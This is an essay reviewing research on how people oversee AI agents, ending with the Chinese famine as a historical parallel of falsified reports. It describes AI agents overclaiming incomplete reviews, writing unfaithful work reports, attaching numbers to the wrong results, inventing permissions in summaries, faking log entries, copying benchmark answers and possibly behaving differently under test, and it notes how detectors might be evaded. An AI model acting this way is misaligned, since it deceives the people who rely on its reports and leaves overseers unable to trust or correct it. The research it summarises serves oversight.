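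A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a more reliable agent could be harder to oversee, because reviewers would see a longer run of good work before each fault. Mitchell and colleagues connect this kind of problem with what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

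### Following an agent's steps

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed.

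The display contained much of the information participants needed, but it was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. It could also be wrong. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed a log entry that listed all three items as in the cart, when the browser showed only two.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a "citation" display explained the answer with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

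People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a sensible plan can hide a badly executed step, such as reading only the first part of a page. Strict process-based oversight would require reviewers to check how the agent carried out each step, which participants found exhausting.

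The third study tested a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
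| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole difference came from their rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface.

The interface helped people find evidence faster because they could click on a requirement and go straight to the matching screenshot. But it relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think these ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts where mistakes would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and then missed errors elsewhere. Accuracy may also have been similar because participants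 could redo the task in a browser with either display.

A better layout can't show reviewers information the agent never looked for. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right, but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

### Training on approval

The faults in both experiments were planted or accidental. A more worrying possibility is that training selects for faults that people overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reports the best-known experiment on this.

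They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from models that had learned to imitate human judgements. For the programs, it depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Human evaluators then judged work produced before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program.

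The training made people approve more of the models' work, but barely made the work more correct. The table shows how often people approved incorrect work.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed every test evaluators wrote. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set but passed all of the evaluator's tests.

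Later work has made this result much less certain. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The models that supplied the reward never saw the stories, so training could reward an argument only for sounding right.

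Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used general chatbot preferences, with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they kept their other changes but cut the stories short again and hid them from the model that supplied the reward, the trained model learned little. It still did not gain reward while becoming less accurate, so the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two versions, but they found that the program tasks had a milder form of the same problem, with roughly a third of the task descriptions cut short.

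The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training in which the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it. It is better evidence about training in which the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't recognise it. This harder situation resembles the case Lang and colleagues analysed mathematically, where the reviewer sees only part of what happened, and it may become common as AI takes on work that people can't check. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that such training can also make models indifferent to truth, and that one result is "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

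### Help from a second AI

One response to these failures is debate, which gives the reviewer a second AI that argues against the one under review. Researchers often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Judges remained overconfident after debates, though less so than after consultancy.

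The largest recent test, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 human participants. It used little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy again brought no improvement. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but individual judges remained unreliable, since guessing between the two possible answers would have been right half the time.

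When the researchers combined judges' answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after a debate did not help. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the programming study, since judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. But judges were that confident in only about a quarter of cases.

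Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered Gemma-3-4B's, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. In panels made of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

Carro and colleagues also review when debate helped in earlier experiments. Judges benefited when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, and one study found that it helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one experiment, training AIs to debate made them exploit flawed rewards less, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

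Most of these experiments make the two answers equally likely to be right. In practice, a reviewer may know that the AI is usually correct and so have good reason to defer to it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with 192 participants and a model that was right 75% of the time. Participants who read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it had no overall advantage, but they were more accurate when the model was wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

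Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment. They concluded that people had probably helped partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. That advantage shrinks as AI systems learn more, and it would be little use against a catastrophe in an area the reviewer knows nothing about.

Critiques and other advice have a similar problem, because reviewers may copy the advice instead of using it to look more closely. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to help people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote was more accurate (71% against 60.5%). Using the human vote for those sentences and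 the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing the raters search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

When the assistant also showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. As raters gained practice, the search results stopped helping, and assistance that more strongly suggested an answer made the raters perform worse. CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that wrote critiques of code, was better than individual people at finding faults. But Jain and colleagues report that a person working with it did no better than the AI alone.

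AI critics can find faults that people would not look for. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collected scientists' opinions of AI-written reviews of research papers. Several praised the AI for finding faults in the code behind a paper, and one noted that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code". Another thought the AI was probably right, but had not read all the code and could not be certain. One scientist used another AI tool to check the criticism. A reviewer can therefore learn of a fault from a good critic and still have to trust that the critic is right.

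Reviewers don't always act on their doubts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

### Faults that someone already knew about

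An experimenter needs to know the right answer to score a reviewer, so every fault in these studies is one that somebody could recognise. The studies therefore can't test the strong reading, in which no true summary would lead a reviewer to reject the world. They also can't show how people would judge a future whose value is in dispute, whereas a programmer who misses the refund problem will agree that it is a defect as soon as someone points it out.

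The tasks were also small. Most took a few minutes, and a reviewer could have inspected everything relevant. People might do worse with a plan of a million steps, though they would presumably have months, specialists and better tools for a decision that important. The experiments contained far more faults than a reliable system would produce. One function in three had a silent defect, and half of the answers in the last browser study were wrong. Reviewers who expect a fault only once in 10,000 tasks may not look as hard.

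In most of these studies, nobody was trying to hide anything. The exceptions are debates and consultancies, where the researchers told an AI to defend a false answer. But a judge in a debate knows that one side is wrong, a warning that reviewers of an ordinary report don't get. Tools for detecting planted deception may not help with misleading work that arises in training. One kind of detector, based on a model's internal activations, had almost perfectly identified programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. When Wen and colleagues tried this kind of detector on their own models, it did little better than guessing.

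The programming study gives a rough idea of how much selection could increase the share of defects that reviewers miss. Reviewers missed 61% of silent defects overall. They caught the billing defect 75% of the time, but only one of 12 caught a defect that merged back-to-back classes into one booking. A process that kept whichever of the six defects reviewers were least likely to notice would raise the miss rate from 61% to 92%, even if it did not understand the reviewers or intend to deceive them.

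Adding reviewers would help less with a fault like the booking defect. If five people worked independently and each had a 39% chance of catching a defect, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 92%. For the booking defect, that chance would be only 35%. Reviewers who share an AI-written critique may also not be independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but a shared critique that omitted a serious fault could lead everyone to miss it.

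The group's decision rule also matters. If one of five reviewers finds the booking defect and the other four don't, a majority vote will approve the code. Voting improved accuracy in the debate experiment, where mistakes were common on both sides, but it is a poor rule for a fault that only one person has noticed. Letting any reviewer stop the work until the others have examined the evidence would catch this defect, but it would also cause more false alarms.

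## Measurements of how accurately AI agents report their own work

Participants in those experiments could inspect the code or follow the agent's steps, but people who give an agent several hours of work often see only its *work report*, its final account of what it did and achieved. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that software developers now set a task, leave, and come back to a report. In "vibe coding", where people describe what they want and barely look at the code, the report may be their main reason for accepting the work. An agent that continues the task later also relies on the report. The work report is therefore probably the summary that people depend on most when they approve an agent's work.

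Researchers can check a work report against the *log*, a record of every command the agent ran and every result it received. If an agent reports reading 40 files and the log shows it opened 25, the claim is false. This check doesn't assess the quality of the work, which can be good or bad whether or not the report is accurate.

An agent may make a false claim because it made a careless error, such as miscounting files, or because it overstated its success. It may also have deceived the reader, which requires that it had the truth available and made the false claim in order to mislead. A log can show that a claim is false, and sometimes that the agent had already received the information that contradicts it, but it rarely shows why the agent made the claim.

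### Reviews that agents did not finish

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing sets of files. The models had to plan a software team's next round of work, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review the configuration of computing infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. Every task was feasible, and each set of files was small enough for every model to take in at once. The instructions asked the models to explain how they had scoped the review.

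The researchers counted a file as read if the agent, or any helper agent it used, saw at least one line unique to that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. An AI judge then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of unread files. The judge classed a report as misleading if it falsely claimed a complete review or did not disclose that files were left unread. Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% came with a misleading report, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

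The table shows how six of the models reported their incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
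| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false statement about its coverage, but it usually left out the decisive fact. Counting only false statements would rank it as the most honest model in the table, although Claude Opus 5 admitted its gaps much more often.

Agents opened every file in 366 runs and gave misleading reports in another 622. If no report on the 366 complete reviews mentioned a gap, a reader who assumed a review was complete, whether its report claimed completeness or just mentioned no gap, would have been right in 366 of 988 cases, or 37%. In about 18% of the runs where agents opened every file, they still read less than half of the lines.

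The researchers had planted one to four defects in each task to find out whether the unread files mattered. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read the relevant lines and 2% when they had not, so the false claim did not itself cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete and could finish it or ask for another.

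Adding helper agents did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of helpers. Agents with helpers opened more of the files, but 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still had misleading reports. This share rose among the Claude models. One possible reason is that the main agent sees only what its helpers report, so the user receives a summary of summaries. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

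They suggest two ways training could produce these reports. A grader who sees only the final message may prefer a convincing claim of completion to an honest admission, and the claim stays easy to make as the work gets harder. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, in which case training never distinguished finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive, and the experiment did not test either.

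The first explanation fits an earlier case. OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after that change, yet 94% of their incomplete reviews in this experiment were misleading.

The 67.9% figure should not be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks and made them demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The experiment identifies false and incomplete accounts, but it can't separate carelessness from deception. The log showed each agent that it had not opened a file, but an agent may fail to use that information.

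### Reports from real software projects

Yang and colleagues studied conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from consenting developers who used coding agents on public software projects. They first looked for cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims, some in more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

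| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent announced that it had changed every control on a page, but some still had the old design |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented one possible cause of a silent audio player as the established cause |
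| Evidence attached to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check had covered the old one |

In one case of overstated success, a user told the agent that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create the tables at startup, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained. The agent then looked again at the routine that was supposed to create the tables. The routine discarded any group of database instructions that began with a comment. Every group began with one, so the routine had discarded them all.

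Many of the other cases also combined real work with a false conclusion. One agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Checking that the tests had passed would not have revealed the mistake.

This collection omits any false claim that the user didn't notice or the agent didn't admit. To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports and compared them with the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. Developers who agree to publish their logs may not be typical, and the researchers could not settle every claim, so this rate may not hold for coding agents in general.

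They also built FaithDetector, an automatic checker that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims that can be checked against the log, and looks for evidence on each one. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

| Method | Share of unfaithful claims it found | Share of its alarms that were correct |
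|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector found the discrepancy, and the simple request did not. FaithDetector also raised some false alarms, such as objecting that nobody had confirmed that a file existed when a standard command normally creates it.

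The test covered 2,356 claims. The published rates imply that about 480 were unfaithful and that FaithDetector missed about 60 of these. These misses would matter more if developers trained agents to avoid its alarms, because the training would reward the kinds of false claims that the detector overlooks as much as it rewards accurate reports. Yang and colleagues warn that agents might learn to evade an imperfect detector.

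This study can identify some simple errors, such as wrong counts, and many overstatements, but it can't show what the agent intended. An agent's later admission is weak evidence that it knew the truth earlier, since agents often admitted a mistake only after a new check.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong results

Some agents now run experiments and write scientific papers about them. In a public test called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each tried to write follow-up papers on fifteen research problems. An AI judge passed 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Commentators tended to describe such failures as fabrication.

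Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked a sample of 256 numbers in these papers against the files the agents left behind. Of these, 211 were results, and the rest were settings or other numbers. The files supported 158 of the results and did not support 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run, and six had no source. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are real values from the wrong source.

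For example, one agent wrote in its paper that a method increased the number of operations in a quantum computation by a factor of 1.57, but in the agent's files, 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. Another agent reported the result of one run as the average of three runs.

A reviewer who searched the files for each number would miss most of these mistakes, because the search would usually find a matching value. In the researchers' samples, this kind of search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers therefore built a stricter checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to matching values in the files. The checker repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if its match is close enough and better than all the others.

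One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749, and the checker certified the number because it found 0.87487 in a result file under a label containing the word "entropy". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was an unrelated setting, so the checker did not certify the result.

Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified came from the right source. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were also correct, so a reviewer who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. An AI model that saw the same evidence as the annotators recognised far more of the correct numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

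One agent's result suggests that checking only the most prominent numbers may not be enough. The test's official judge gave Claude Opus 5.5 almost the same integrity score as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified 63% of Sol's numbers and only 14% of Opus 5.5's. The judge applied only two or three criteria per paper about where the numbers came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline results correctly while much of the rest was hard to trace, though they would need a larger sample to confirm this.

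The files can show where a number came from, but not why the agent used it. An agent that reports its best run as an average may have copied the wrong line by mistake or chosen the more flattering number on purpose. A number with no source in the files is not proof of fabrication, because the agent may have calculated it without saving the result.

### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Agents on long tasks run out of room for their own history. A common solution is *compaction*, in which the agent writes a summary of its work, the system discards most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. The same model reads the summary in a fresh session, and often no person reads it.

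In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied whether these summaries contain false statements about what the agent is permitted to do. Chu gave small open models office and programming tasks, each with a list of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. The list was separate from the agent's memory, so Chu could use it to check whether a statement about permissions was true.

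The table gives the results for two models on new tasks. A false restriction is a requirement that did not exist, such as needing approval to publish on an internal site. A false permission treats a forbidden or unapproved action as allowed.

| Model | Summaries | False restriction | False permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

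Two AI readers confirmed these cases, but they read only the summaries a simple program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. Two people who checked a sample found more false statements than the AI readers did. The models are much weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

False permissions are rarer but more dangerous. In one task, a colleague approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The agent's summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal. Chu restarted the agent from this point four times, and it renamed the folder twice. When Chu replaced the false sentence with harmless filler, the agent renamed the folder in none of four attempts.

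Across two sets of such tests, removing false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Agents that kept their full history took no unauthorised actions. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu combined the two sets after seeing the results, and the drop was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. There was only weak evidence that false restrictions change an agent's behaviour on new tasks.

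A small error rate can add up over a long task. If each summary independently had a 1.3% chance of introducing a false permission, an agent that summarized its history 50 times would have about a 48% chance of introducing at least one.

Many of the false restrictions look like mistakes rather than deception. In 46 of the 64 that Chu traced, the agent had linked the action with approval in its earlier reasoning, often as a guess. It then stated the guess as a requirement in its summary. The agents' instructions had included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where approval requirements come from, the rate of confirmed false restrictions on new tasks fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

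### Evidence of deception

Chu cites an OpenAI report on compaction summaries that two of its models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of the other's for instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. It reported that better grading had lowered the rate in later training. An instruction to hide a failure is much stronger evidence of deception than a false claim of success, because the agent that wrote it had represented the truth in some form.

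Developers also publish figures on honesty in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), page 155 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Fable 5 a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Smyth and colleagues found that Fable 5 gave misleading reports for 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The tests used different tasks, so both results can be right, and together they suggest that a model's honesty on one kind of report does not reliably predict its honesty on another.

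Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed some instructions to assert claims it knew were false. This is closer to deception than an unnoticed gap in a file review is, though the model was doing as asked. Anthropic's monitoring found no "long-horizon strategic deception or oversight evasion".

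OpenAI uses one model to read the logs of other models inside the company. AINews reports that this system has examined tens of millions of logs from coding agents, and that deception and concealed uncertainty each affected less than 1% of the traffic. At that scale, even 1% would be at least 100,000 logs. OpenAI also reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, some from real use and some from testers trying to provoke failures. That comparison concerns how the models handle harmful requests, so it does not show whether Astra describes its own work more honestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

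Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's November 2026 audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked one of the model's choices to signs that it thought it was being tested in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's card for the model gives little indication of how this changed its behaviour. If models report more honestly when they suspect a test, developers' figures will be too favourable.

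### When nobody can check the log

The researchers could catch these false reports because they had records to check them against, such as a full log, a set of result files or a list of permissions. Reviewers may not have time for that comparison. The logs used in *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) contained more than 63,000 actions. At one minute per action, a person would need about 1,050 hours to read them, or six months of full-time work.

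An AI can read the logs instead, but it may not recognise a problem that nobody has described to it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which an agent had looked through a project's history to find the correct solution to its task. Claude called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the cheating only after it received a description of the known problem.

The tool Hodoscope looks for unusual behaviour without a list of faults. It groups similar actions, highlights those that are more common for one model or task than for others, and leaves a person to decide whether they are suspicious. On three sets of logs, Hodoscope led to a confirmed case of cheating within about the first four actions, with 6 to 23 times less reading than a random search. It also revealed that several models had been copying answers in the programming test Commit0. After the organisers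 closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. But Hodoscope depends on differences between groups, so it would probably not highlight a form of cheating that every model used equally often.

Agents can also falsify their logs. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some agents expected a grader to read their logs and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked actions. A log is therefore reliable evidence only if something outside the agent's control records it.

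Agents could make their reports easier to check by linking each claim to its evidence. Yang and colleagues propose that a report include the version the agent tested, the test conditions and whatever remains unchecked. A reader could then look up one entry instead of searching the whole log. This works for claims such as "I read every file", which a person can check against a list of file names.

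Even a complete and honest log would not be enough to check a claim such as "this plan is safe" if nobody could follow the plan. The false claims in these studies concerned facts that people could understand once somebody had found them, such as an unopened file or a discarded instruction. The log of such a plan might contain no fact of this kind, and a reviewer could read every line without learning whether the agent's conclusion was true. The reviewer might then ask another AI to interpret the log, but would receive another summary. If people had trained that AI on their own judgements of simpler logs, it might have become a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude instead of what the log means.

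## Historical disasters that official summaries did not show

Governments and investors relied on summaries of summaries long before AI agents wrote any. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 and the failure of top-rated American mortgage securities both developed while the people in charge were reading reassuring figures.

### A harvest that existed on paper

In 1958, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and merge its farms into large communes. The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths, and *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Xun Zhou, 2016) mentions one of 55 million. False records are one reason for the uncertainty. In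 Taihe county, for example, an official put the deaths for 1960 at 68,000, when the famine had killed over 85,000 people there.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials competed to report record harvests. On 8 June 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By late September, Qinghai was claiming 64 tonnes. Claims for rice rose from 25 tonnes a hectare in July to 450 in September.

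Information went up the hierarchy one level at a time, so exaggerations in the villages became part of county and provincial totals. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 harvest. The table compares some of these reports with revised figures.

| Province | Reported (million tonnes) | Revised (million tonnes) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
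| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |

Leaders in Beijing knew that the provinces were exaggerating their harvests. In November 1958, Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for this when he estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The later recalculation gave about 200 million, so even his minimum was about 88% too high. Tan could not correct the reports accurately because he didn't know how much they were exaggerated.

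Beijing had few other ways to check. The government had closed the private grain markets, so a shortage could not show up as rising prices. Newspapers celebrated the records, and local officials staged tours for visiting leaders. The national statistics bureau relied on local bureaus that answered to local leaders. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever would please those leaders, but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

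### How the figures took food from villages

From 1955 to 1957, the state based each area's grain quota on its normal yield and fixed it for three years. In 1958, it switched to estimates of the coming harvest. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that officials had to collect 80% to 90% of any surplus, so a false report of a large harvest increased the amount of grain they had to collect.

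Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes of grain and needs 70 to live on, but reports 188. It seems to have a surplus of 118 tonnes, and if the state takes 85% of that, it takes the entire harvest. The actual increases in what the Chinese state took were smaller, but it still took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, from a harvest that was 13% smaller. When officials could not find the grain they had reported, they accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes.

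The imaginary surplus affected other decisions. Mao proposed planting less grain, and the area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tonnes in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. In 1960, when the most people died, state granaries still held 16.5 million tonnes.

Mao promoted enthusiastic officials and removed cautious ones, including the leader of Henan. This selection pressure, which acted on people rather than plans, gave each official a reason to exaggerate, so no one had to plan the overall deception.

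### Disagreements about the cause

Economists disagree about how much the false reports mattered. Meng and colleagues calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, and they estimate that about 804 would have been enough to prevent deaths from starvation. The food was therefore very unevenly distributed, and even an accurate national average would have looked like enough to live on.

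They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person, which they attribute to an inflexible quota system. Suppose two regions have equal populations and each needs 50 units of grain. One expects to harvest 100 units and the other 60, so the state sets their quotas at the expected surpluses, 50 and 10. If both harvests fall 20% short, the regions produce 80 and 48. After meeting their quotas, the more productive region has 30 units left and the other has 38.

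This could happen without lying, because the expected harvests could come from honest records of earlier years. Meng and colleagues estimate that the mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the deaths. They estimated harvests from weather, land and other data that officials had less reason or opportunity to falsify.

Fan and colleagues reply that the system was flexible when Beijing knew what was happening. After floods in 1954, the state reduced the grain it took from Hubei from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tonnes and sent the province 450,000 tonnes. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces whose harvests had fallen further tended to face lower demands. They conclude that the system failed to adjust in those two years because Beijing had false information.

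Both explanations can be partly right, though they imply different remedies. If Fan and colleagues are right, honest reports would have prevented many deaths, but if Meng and colleagues are right, an honest report of a bad harvest would often have arrived too late to change the quota.

Other studies examine why some officials took more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributes this to ambition. It found that excess procurement was about 3% higher in provinces whose leaders were alternate members of the party's Central Committee and could still hope for promotion to full membership. However, in 2023 the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, warned that errors may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) tested the idea again by comparing officials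 ranked close to the boundary between alternate and full membership, and found a procurement gap three times the average gap.

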